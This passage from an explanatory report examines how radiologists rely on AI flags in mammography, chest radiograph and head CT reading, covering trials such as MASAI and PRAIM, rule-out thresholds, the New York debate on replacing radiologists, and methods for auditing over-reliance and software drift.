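It is unclear whether the joint rate would rise or fall. In the 2023 experiment with false labels on chest radiographs, labeling a cancer-free patient abnormal raised unnecessary CT recommendations by at least 29 percentage points. If software falsely flags 10% of healthy patients, that effect would add 2.9 points to the joint rate. To offset this, the rate of false reports on unflagged patients would have to fall by about 3.2 points. In Taib's experiment, AI lowered readers' recall rate for falsely flagged women by 18 points, which would lower the joint rate by 1.8 points at the same flag rate. Both experiments used difficult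 images, so either effect would probably be smaller on ordinary scans.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concludes from Taib's study that false prompts pose comparatively little risk to a radiologist's judgement, and that a clean result may be the most dangerous AI result. That is fair when comparing one false prompt with one missed cancer in that experiment, but it doesn't settle where to set the threshold, because avoiding one miss may take hundreds of extra false prompts.

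Extra prompts also take time. Suppose each flag adds 10 seconds to reading a mammogram. If 14% of mammograms are flagged, readers must save 1.6 seconds on each unflagged one to finish on time. If 41.8% are flagged, they must save 7.2 seconds, about a quarter of the 29 seconds that Gommers's readers took without AI. The unflagged scans they would be hurrying through contain all the cancers the software missed. A manager who looks only at average reading time could therefore mistake growing over-reliance for efficiency.

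### When software can miss less without flagging more

Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should calibrate thresholds with the harm from missed cancers in mind, and AuntMinnie likewise stresses keeping the software's misses to a minimum. Manufacturers would presumably like to do this without adding prompts, since radiologists already complain about false ones, but they can't do it by changing the threshold alone. A lower threshold still flags every scan that the higher one did, so each additional cancer scan it flags adds a prompt.

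Manufacturers can reduce both misses and false flags by improving the model. In Stockholm, Aidoc's product made fewer errors of both kinds than product B. Giving the model more information, such as a patient's earlier scans, might have a similar effect. Manufacturers could also fix a known source of false flags, then lower the threshold until the total number of flags returns to its original level. Product A looks like a good candidate for this because it often flagged the falx.

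Some products put several prompts on one mammogram. Showing only the strongest would reduce the number of prompts while flagging the same scans, but a cancer at the site of a hidden prompt would be easier to miss.

Without improvements like these, a hospital has to choose between more false alarms and more missed findings, and hospitals may reasonably choose differently. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeds on head CT, suggests that trauma centres may get more from software with high precision, while general hospitals may prefer triage designed for a high negative predictive value. However, a high negative predictive value may say little about the software's quality in a general hospital, because bleeds are less common there and even poor software will achieve one.

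### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Some researchers propose a "rule-out" policy, in which radiologists don't read the lowest-scoring scans and a low score counts as an official clearance. In the formula for joint sensitivity, the detection rate for unflagged scans then falls to zero, because nobody reads them. US rules don't allow triage software to be used this way.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many cancers would be missed if software cleared every mammogram at or below a given risk score. The study used 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, which radiologists had read in the normal way. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer within a year of 864 of them (0.76%). An open-source model called Mirai scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer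 within a year.

Their gross measure counts every cancer among the cleared mammograms, while their net measure leaves out those the radiologists also missed, since skipping the reading would have made no difference to those women. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows how much better radiologists would have to read the remaining mammograms to keep the total number of missed cancers the same.

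| Highest score cleared | Mammograms cleared | Missed cancers, gross | Missed cancers, net | Cancers in the remaining mammograms that radiologists had missed | Share of these they would need to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | More than all of them |

The paper calls the 0.20 threshold mathematically optimal because it gives the highest sum of sensitivity (74%) and specificity (75%). This is a narrow sense of optimal, because maximising that sum treats missing one cancer as exactly as bad as reading 131 healthy mammograms. That ratio comes from the mix of scans in the data, which had 131 healthy mammograms for each one with cancer, rather than from weighing the harms.

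Radiologists might well read the remaining mammograms better. Bernstein and colleagues point out that radiologists would have fewer scans to read, that cancer would be more common among those scans, and that radiologists would know the software had kept them. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed, a hypothetical figure from the paper, 121 fewer cancers would still be detected at the 0.20 threshold. At the 0.05 threshold, there would be no drop in detected cancers, and about nine more might be found. If they found only 10%, about 17 fewer would be detected at the 0.05 threshold.

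The 30% may be too high at that threshold. Clearing 36% of mammograms raises cancer prevalence among the rest only from 0.76% to 1.1%, which seems too small to make radiologists find even the 23% needed to break even. Higher thresholds raise prevalence more, but they also leave more cancers to make up for. If radiologists become more suspicious, they will probably also recall more healthy women.

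Rule-out also spares some women an unnecessary recall. The 0.05 threshold, which clears 36% of mammograms, would have cleared 2,444 women without cancer whom the radiologists had recalled, about 81 for each net missed cancer. The 0.20 threshold would have cleared 5,803, about 41 for each. If radiologists read the remaining mammograms as before, and reading time is ignored, the 0.05 threshold is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than about 81 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

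A department could also use the same scores as ordinary flags and keep reading every mammogram. If the radiologists' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points on the unflagged mammograms, they would miss about 16 more cancers at the 0.05 threshold and 71 more at 0.20. Rule-out would save reading time but miss roughly twice as many, 30 at 0.05 and 141 at 0.20. At 0.20, even flags would reduce the total number of cancers found, because the radiologists would miss those 71 and could gain at most the 66 they had missed among the flagged mammograms.

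All these counts come from one hospital system and one model. Mirai uses only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones too. It also predicts risk, and software built to detect cancer might clear fewer scans that contain it. Bernstein and colleagues recommend no threshold, but offer the method for hospitals to use on their own past scans. They suggest that a regulator could allow rule-out as long as it doesn't increase the total number of missed cancers, once a reader study has measured how much better radiologists do on the remaining scans.

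The gap between gross and net depends on how often the software and the radiologists miss the same disease. In San Francisco, radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers cleared at 0.20. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the software and the radiologists missed entirely different bleeds. The paper rightly gives this as a reason to combine them, but it is also a strong argument against rule-out, because a radiologist would have caught every bleed that the software cleared.

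### Autonomous sorting of chest radiographs

Software that clears normal chest radiographs has had larger tests. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% for abnormal radiographs. Specificity was 94.8%, with a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective.

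The review gives 42.3% as the weighted average share of radiographs that the software cleared, but this is the simple average of the 12 results. Weighting by the number of radiographs gives about 77%, because three very large studies dominate. Neither figure is much use as a target. In an Indian study, software cleared 99.8% of about a million radiographs, more than in any other study, but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

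In their review, Vasilev and colleagues rely most on a prospective study of 575,549 screening radiographs in Moscow, which several of them co-wrote. The software cleared 54.8% of the radiographs, and 290 of those were abnormal. The reviewers report no false positives among more than 315,000 normal radiographs, which is hard to believe. They reconstructed most of the counts from published accuracy figures, and here they seem to have counted every radiograph the software didn't clear as abnormal. That would mean 45% of people at a preventive check had abnormal radiographs, while the review's introduction gives a range of 1% to 20%. If the true figure was 10%, specificity was about 61%. Sensitivity would still be about 99.5%, so the mistake affects the estimated workload far more than the estimated number of missed abnormalities.

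Comparisons with radiologists also need care. In one dataset, the software caught 98% of abnormal radiographs and radiologists caught only 48%, but the software's specificity was 38% and theirs was 96%. Much of that difference comes from the software's lower threshold for calling a radiograph abnormal.

According to the review, the Moscow model cut costs by 43.7%, and having two independent programs check every radiograph would still save 40.4%. Vasilev and colleagues expect this double check to eliminate clinically significant errors. That would require the programs never to miss the same important finding, but small or faint abnormalities are likely to be hard for both.

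*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, another systematic review, disagrees and advises against using a negative AI result alone to rule out a significant finding, even when the negative predictive value is high. Of its 21 studies, 18 were retrospective and none measured patient outcomes. Its conclusion seems better supported by the evidence. Letting AI clear normal chest radiographs may prove safe in some screening programmes, but two prospective studies are too few to show that it is safe in hospitals generally.

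### The case for separate roles

The best argument for dividing the work between radiologists and software is that having them work together on every scan has been disappointing. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue that merging human and AI judgement produces both automation bias and automation neglect, so each side should have its own tasks. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

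The editorial describes three arrangements. AI could prepare the clinical background before the radiologist reads the scan, draft the report afterwards, or take on part of the caseload. In the third arrangement, called case allocation, AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, says that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation, including ruling out normal scans. They don't support full automation, and they call for pilot programmes with openly shared results and a new system of clinical certification.

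*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a more specific version that Rajpurkar has since proposed. AI would read the cases in which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing AI output only when they were unsure. The proposal draws on the mixed results of the experiment with 227 radiologists.

Separation prevents careless reading of cleared scans, because nobody reads them. But it turns partial reliance on the software into total reliance, so it is an improvement only if the software misses very little that a radiologist would have caught, or if radiologists use the saved time well. The software can still bias how people read the remaining scans, since they know it did not clear them. It can also be wrong with high confidence, as it was in the radiographer experiment.

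Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, so he may have a commercial interest in how hospitals divide this work. This is one more reason to want the pilot results he asks for, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### The call to replace radiologists in New York

On March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed it. He suggested that AI could read breast screening images first and radiologists could check only the abnormal ones, a rule-out policy that would bring major savings and better access. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer". *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says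 he's ready to replace*, in Radiology Business, gives the fullest account.

David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that his network's AI was better than human beings. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that claim to Katz. Lubarsky added that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This gross figure means little unless we know how many women the software clears. In San Francisco, Mirai did equally well at a threshold that cleared only 10% of mammograms. At the threshold that cleared 75%, about 26 in 10,000 of the cleared mammograms were from women with cancer. Westchester's software may be much better than Mirai, but we can't tell from Lubarsky's figure.

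Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and death. Frances Quee, president of the Doctors Council (2026), whose union represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said that technology should strengthen physicians' judgement and not replace it. Both speak for people whose jobs are at stake, and neither offered figures. The San Francisco data support Suhail's worry, since 141 women whose cancers radiologists had caught would have received a clear result at the 0.20 threshold. The data also suggest that the harm could be far smaller if a hospital cleared only the lowest-scoring fifth of scans.

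Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings instead. He said at a conference in April that radiology labour makes up less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion annual budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a structural deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner's figures cover only cost, while Katz's hope of screening more women also depends on how many radiologists a hospital can recruit.

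## What happened in clinical use, and how a department can measure its own reliance on flags

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older marking software for mammograms, was already widespread in the United States when large studies by Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no gain in accuracy. The review *New Frontiers in Breast Cancer Imaging* reports that CAD lowered specificity on film mammograms without finding more cancers, and that a later study found no improvement on digital ones. It also cites a British analysis that found one radiologist with CAD was unlikely to be cost-effective compared with two radiologists, because CAD led to more recalls.

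CAD could mark cancers, but using it didn't make screening more accurate. Newer software therefore also needs to be tested by comparing what happens to patients whose scans are read with and without it.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The strongest such test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

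Sánchez summarises the trial's three main analyses. The most recent is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The recall and false-positive rates below come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

| Measure | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
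| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Radiologists found about 29% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. That reduction implies that roughly seven in eight mammograms had one reader instead of two. If radiologists had badly neglected the low-scoring mammograms, there would usually have been no second reader to catch the cancers they missed.

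### What interval cancers can reveal

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round. They matter because a detection rate counts only the cancers radiologists find at screening. Suppose a new tool leads radiologists to find ten more of the cancers it marks and to miss four more of those it doesn't. The detection rate rises, and nobody learns about the four until the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

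In MASAI, the interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. A modest rise is still possible, but the result makes widespread neglect of the low-scoring mammograms unlikely.

Based on the published rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval gives only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably slow-growing ones that would have appeared at a later screening round or never caused symptoms.

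The trial's sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Finding more slow-growing cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had had the control group's interval-cancer rate, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. As Sánchez notes, none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

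Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of what radiologists miss, because many were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 8 of 46 interval cancers as false negatives and another 10 as showing slight but significant signs.

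If about a third of the roughly 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group were visible at screening, radiologists missed around 30. Ten more misses would increase that number by a third but raise the interval-cancer rate by only about 11%, and the trial was too small to detect a rise of that size reliably.

### How German radiologists treated a prompt to look again

MASAI shows the combined result of AI support, but not how radiologists responded to individual prompts. PRAIM, a German study, recorded those responses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI made by Vara. The examination counted towards the AI group if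 at least one of them used it.

The viewer tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations "normal" in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% that the software scored as most suspicious. The radiologist first read these examinations without any marks. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

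| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 | |
| Software score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown after a negative reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

These radiologists changed their decision after about half of the alerts, and the consensus meeting that followed recalled about half of the women whose assessment had changed. Of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

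At least 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw were on examinations that showed cancer. The figure may be higher because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. An earlier example assumed that missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, which makes a recall worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 2%. By that standard, recalling all the women with rejected alerts would have been better than recalling none if more than about 23 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

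The safety net's design probably helped radiologists take the alerts seriously. An alert appeared in only about 1 in 117 examinations, always after the radiologist had just judged the scan normal, and showed where to look. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a "normal" tag nor an alert. Radiologists can spare the extra time when alerts are this rare. However, PRAIM didn't compare the safety net with other designs, so it can't show which of these features mattered.

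Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be a slight overstatement, because the other radiologist could have reported some of them independently. But the number is plausible. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. One more cancer per 1,000 women would be about 260 more in a group of this size.

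This adjustment mattered a lot, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to their usual software for the others, so the control group contained more women with cancer. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Several further analyses gave similar results. PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of its authors work for Vara.

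About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000) were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never become invasive. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show how many women the earlier diagnosis helped.

Two other evaluations found gains. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, AI acted as an additional reader that sent suspicious examinations back for human review, and early detection rose by 5% to 13%. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, reports 10.4% more cancers detected with no increase in recalls.

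### What happened to mammograms tagged "normal"

PRAIM also allows a rough check on omission errors in practice. The software analysed the control group's mammograms too, but the radiologists who reported them used a viewer that did not show its results. The table compares examinations tagged "normal" in the two groups, using unadjusted counts.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
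|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. This is what one would expect if a "normal" tag made them less careful. The difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

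Other details are evidence against carelessness. Radiologists in the AI group sent just as many of these examinations to a consensus meeting and recalled slightly more of the women, whereas we would expect less careful readers to recall fewer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias, but these unadjusted figures don't show a reduction.

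The choice of viewer could also explain the gap. The AI viewer lacked some functions that help with suspicious images, such as zooming in on all four views at once. A radiologist who noticed something on a "normal" examination may have switched to the usual software to look more closely. If the other reader wasn't using the AI viewer either, any cancer found that way counted towards the control group. A hospital could settle the question by hiding the tag on a random share of examinations.

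### General radiologists with AI and a specialist behind them

Most European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, but in the United States usually only one does, and that reader is often not a breast specialist. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a US study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, in which 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with an AI workflow, up from 3.76 before it. Thirty-five breast specialists using the same workflow found 4.76, which was not significantly different from their earlier rate.

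The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% compared with 9.06%, or roughly 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. This was a better yield than their recalls had before. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a press release from the manufacturer, DeepHealth.

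General radiologists reached the specialists' level using a workflow that included specialists as well as software, so the result cannot be attributed to the software alone. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same deployment, describes the workflow. While reading, the radiologist saw boxes around suspicious regions and one of four levels of suspicion. If the software's score was above a set threshold and the radiologist did not recall the woman, the examination went to a breast specialist. If the specialist agreed with the software, they told the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

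Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations (8%) in this way. Across all the radiologists in that paper, cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000, or about 207 extra cancers. Even if the specialist reviews found all of these, it took 81 reviews to find each extra cancer. In PRAIM, about one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The German software used a much stricter threshold, so it prompted far fewer second looks but may also have missed cancers that the American threshold would have caught.

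The published results don't separate the effect of the boxes from that of the specialist reviews. A department that bought the software without arranging the reviews should not expect the same improvement. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, and they acknowledge that radiologists knew about the reviews, which may have changed how many women the radiologists recalled.

The study compared two periods, September 2021 to May 2022 and August to December 2022, so other changes may have contributed to the results. DeepHealth employs seven of the earlier paper's nine authors. In both periods, radiologists could also see the output of older, non-AI CAD, so the study compares the new software with the old, not with reading unaided.

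### Head CT in routine use

There is less evidence for head CT. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) covers studies up to September 2021 that tested software on realistic groups of patients. Only 16 studies qualified out of 42,870 records, and only three of those put AI into a clinical pathway. For detecting bleeds on CT, pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 90%.

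A later study from Moscow, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, examined routine use of AI on 3,409 head CTs, 1,101 of them with bleeds, from 67 hospitals. The radiologists could see the results of one of three commercial products when they wrote their reports, but did not have to use them. Their sensitivity was 98.9% and their specificity 99.8%, compared with 95.9% and 87.4% for the software.

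These figures can't show whether the software helped, because the study had no group of radiologists working without it. The paper reports that the radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the software had found, and did not use its results in those cases "for unknown reasons". They may have rejected the flags or never opened them.

In the one comparison that the Moscow paper cites, which comes from another clinical study, the software doesn't seem to have shortened the time to a report. Reports took an average of 149.9 minutes with AI and 147.1 without, and radiologists' accuracy was about the same. This is disappointing, because reading a head CT takes only about 8 to 14 minutes and most of the delay comes from waiting. Moving a scan up the queue should help if the queue causes the wait, but it won't help much if radiologists already read emergency scans first, or if the delay comes from transport,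 scanning or getting the report approved.

### Why patients can benefit on average while wrong output does harm

Breast screening programmes found more cancers with AI, while readers in the laboratory studies did worse when the software missed a cancer. Both can be true because good software misses few cancers.

In MASAI, screening and later diagnoses together found about 420 cancers in the AI group. Suppose the software had failed to mark a tenth of them, or 42, and radiologists had become 32 percentage points less likely to find those, as in Taib's eye-tracking experiment. They would have missed about 13 cancers because of the software, but the AI group would still have had about 75 more cancers found than the control group.

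PRAIM's results were similar. Even if over-reliance explained all 16 cancers apparently missing among examinations tagged "normal", the safety net led to many more diagnoses (204). In more than half of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other could still catch a cancer without the tag's influence.

A favourable average is a good reason to use the software, but over-reliance can still harm patients. Those 13 women in the MASAI example would be worse off because of how radiologists used the software, and a department that prevented this would have an even better programme. The average could also be much worse in a hospital where the software misses more disease or nobody else reads the scan.

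### A local audit in eight counts

To measure how far its radiologists rely on flags, a department needs to record for each scan whether the software flagged it, what the radiologist reported, and whether the patient had the disease. The published totals from the Moscow study are enough to fill in a table combining all three.

| | Radiologist reported a bleed | Radiologist reported none |
|---|---|---|
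| Bleed, flagged | 1,044 | 12 |
| Bleed, unflagged | 45 | 0 |
| No bleed, flagged | 0 | 293 |
| No bleed, unflagged | 4 | 2,011 |

Two rates measure how radiologists do when the software is wrong:

- The rate of following wrong flags is the share of falsely flagged scans on which the radiologist reported disease. In Moscow it was 0 of 293.
- The rate of missing unflagged disease is the share of diseased, unflagged scans that the radiologist reported as negative. In Moscow it was 0 of 45.

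The table also gives the rate of dismissing true flags, 12 of 1,056 or 1.1%.

If something happens in none of $n$ cases, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. The radiologists could therefore miss up to about 7% of unflagged bleeds and follow up to about 1% of wrong flags.

Even so, 0 of 45 is much better than the result in Taib's experiment, in which readers with AI missed more than half of the cancers that the software missed. The way the Moscow researchers established the correct answers may partly explain the difference. Their two experts could see both the radiologist's report and the software's result. If both were negative, the experts may have been inclined to agree, and a bleed that everyone missed would have counted as a healthy scan. The counts for the individual products also don't quite add up to the stated totals.

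A department should therefore have experts judge at least some scans without seeing either result. It should also allow time for missed disease to come to light, because an audit that counts only cancers found at screening leaves out the missed cancers that the department most needs to know about. In the studies pooled by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, cancer prevalence was 0.64% to 0.71% when researchers counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% when they included interval cancers.

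The two rates are evidence of automation bias only when compared with the same rates from readings made without the software. In Stockholm, the first readers worked without AI and still missed 7 of the 17 bleeds that Aidoc's product missed.

To get that comparison, a department could run the software silently for some months before switching on the flags, which would show how radiologists do on the same kinds of scan when they don't know the software's result. For software that marks regions, it could instead hold back the marks on a random half of scans until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. All patients would still benefit from the software, and the same radiologists would read both halves over the same weeks. Holding back the result wouldn't work for triage flags, which have to appear before the scan is read.

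It also helps to log what the radiologist saw. PRAIM recorded separately whether an alert was due, whether it appeared and whether the radiologist accepted it. Without such a log, a department can't distinguish a radiologist who rejected a flag from one who signed the report before the flag appeared.

### Why unflagged disease is slow to count

Omission errors are hard to measure because good software misses so little. To collect $n$ diseased scans that the software left unflagged, a department needs about

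$$N = \frac{n}{P\,(1 - Se)}$$

scans, where $P$ is prevalence and $Se$ is sensitivity. At 5% prevalence and 95% sensitivity, 1,000 scans contain 50 with disease, and the software misses 2.5 of those. Fifty missed cases therefore take about 20,000 scans.

| Setting | Prevalence | Software's sensitivity | Scans needed for 50 missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleradiology bleed detector | about 2.7% | 75.6% | about 7,600 |
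| Stockholm, Aidoc's product | 4.5% | 90.3% | about 11,500 |
| Example above | 5% | 95% | 20,000 |
| Example with better software | 5% | 97.5% | 40,000 |
| Breast screening, for illustration | 0.6% | 90% | about 83,000 |

The audit takes longer when the software is better. False flags are much easier to collect than cases of unflagged disease. If specificity is 90%, the same 20,000 scans contain 1,900 false flags, so a department could gather 50 in little more than 500 scans. A busy hospital can find out within weeks whether its radiologists follow false flags, but may need years to find out whether they overlook unflagged disease. Managers who look only at the results they already have will pay too much attention to false flags.

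Even 50 missed cases give only a rough estimate. If radiologists overlooked 15 of them (30%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. By the usual statistical standards, about 34 cases in each period would be enough to detect a change as large as the one in Taib's experiment. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would take about 160 cases in each period, or 64,000 scans before the flags are switched on and 64,000 after.

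Few hospitals could do that alone, but several using the same product could pool their counts. The results would describe the group, not individual radiologists. If 20 people share the reading, 50 missed cases come to two or three each, far too few to judge anyone's work.

The Moscow programme had experts check 80 randomly chosen scans a month for each product. That is useful for monitoring false flags. But at 5% prevalence and 95% sensitivity, a monthly sample of 80 would yield only about one missed case every five months, and collecting 50 missed cases would take more than 20 years. The Moscow sample contained more missed cases because almost a third of its scans showed a bleed.

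### Second readings and planted cases

To find disease that both the software and the radiologist missed, somebody has to reread the scan. Suppose that in the example with 20,000 scans, radiologists catch 35 of the 50 unflagged bleeds. The other 15 are among about 17,100 unflagged scans reported as negative. If a colleague rereads a random tenth of these, or about 1,700 scans, the sample will contain 1.5 missed bleeds on average, and more than one time in five it will contain none. The department could then easily conclude that radiologists had missed nothing.

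A department can do better by rereading scans that are more likely to contain a missed bleed. It could reread more of those that scored just below the alert threshold, as long as it weights each group correctly when estimating the total. It could also run a second company's software silently and reread whatever that flags, although this would leave out any bleed that both products miss. Checking the records of patients who come back within a few weeks costs less, but it will mainly reveal the bleeds that caused harm, since small ones often heal unnoticed.

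Planted cases avoid the wait. The department takes old scans that showed disease but that the software didn't flag, removes the patients' details, and slips them into the worklist. It already knows the correct answer for each scan, so every planted scan provides a measurement. It could also add scans with known false flags, and show the flags to some readers but not others.

A planted scan takes time away from real patients, so it shouldn't go in when the queue is long. Someone has to intercept the report before it triggers a call to the emergency department. Radiologists should agree to the scheme in advance, even if they don't know which cases are planted. They may recognise that a scan is planted if it has no earlier images or patient history.

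Planting one bleed in every 200 scans would also roughly triple the share of unflagged scans with a bleed, from about 0.3% to 0.9%. Bleeds would still be rare, so reading conditions would be much closer to normal than in a test set where most cases are abnormal. But radiologists who know that planted cases exist may read more carefully, and the results would then overstate their usual performance. If the extra care lasted, it would benefit patients, and a department might reasonably continue the scheme for that reason.

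A separate test session is simpler. British breast screening readers already take one called PERFORMS, and AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* describes a study that ran a commercial AI product on the PERFORMS cases. The researchers suggest that such schemes could regularly check AI as they do human readers. These sessions include a far higher share of cancers than routine screening, and readers know they are being tested, so they are better suited to checking the software than to measuring how readers behave in everyday work.

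### Updates and drift

An audit describes one version of the software, and versions change often. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and changed the underlying AI models three times.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the older version, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If the top score counts as a flag, the newer version cut the share of these cancers left unflagged by about half, from 12.9% to 6.5%.

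The newer version brought no such improvement for interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. The older version gave its top score to 45.0% of these cancers and the newer one to 44.5%. The update therefore helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. A department could see a large rise in its software's sensitivity and gain very little, because the extra flags would fall on scans its readers would have reported anyway.

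Even if the software stays the same, its accuracy can also change when new scanners, different settings or a different mix of patients make current images unlike those it learned from. This is known as drift. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a silent trial of mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The AI processed 9,266 cases without influencing care, and the trial showed that current images differed from the historical ones used in training.

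The easiest way to detect drift is to track the share of scans flagged, because counting flags doesn't require anyone to know the correct diagnosis. If a hospital reads 500 head CTs a week and the software normally flags 12% of them, random variation will usually put the weekly figure between about 9% and 15%. A rise to 18% after a new scanner is installed would be a good reason to investigate. But the flag rate can stay the same while the software gets worse, if additional missed bleeds are offset by additional false flags.

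Moscow's monthly checks detected a change of this second kind, in which accuracy itself shifted. One product's specificity improved over time, while the other two stayed stable. Radiologists who had learned to distrust that product's flags in the first months would have been too sceptical later.

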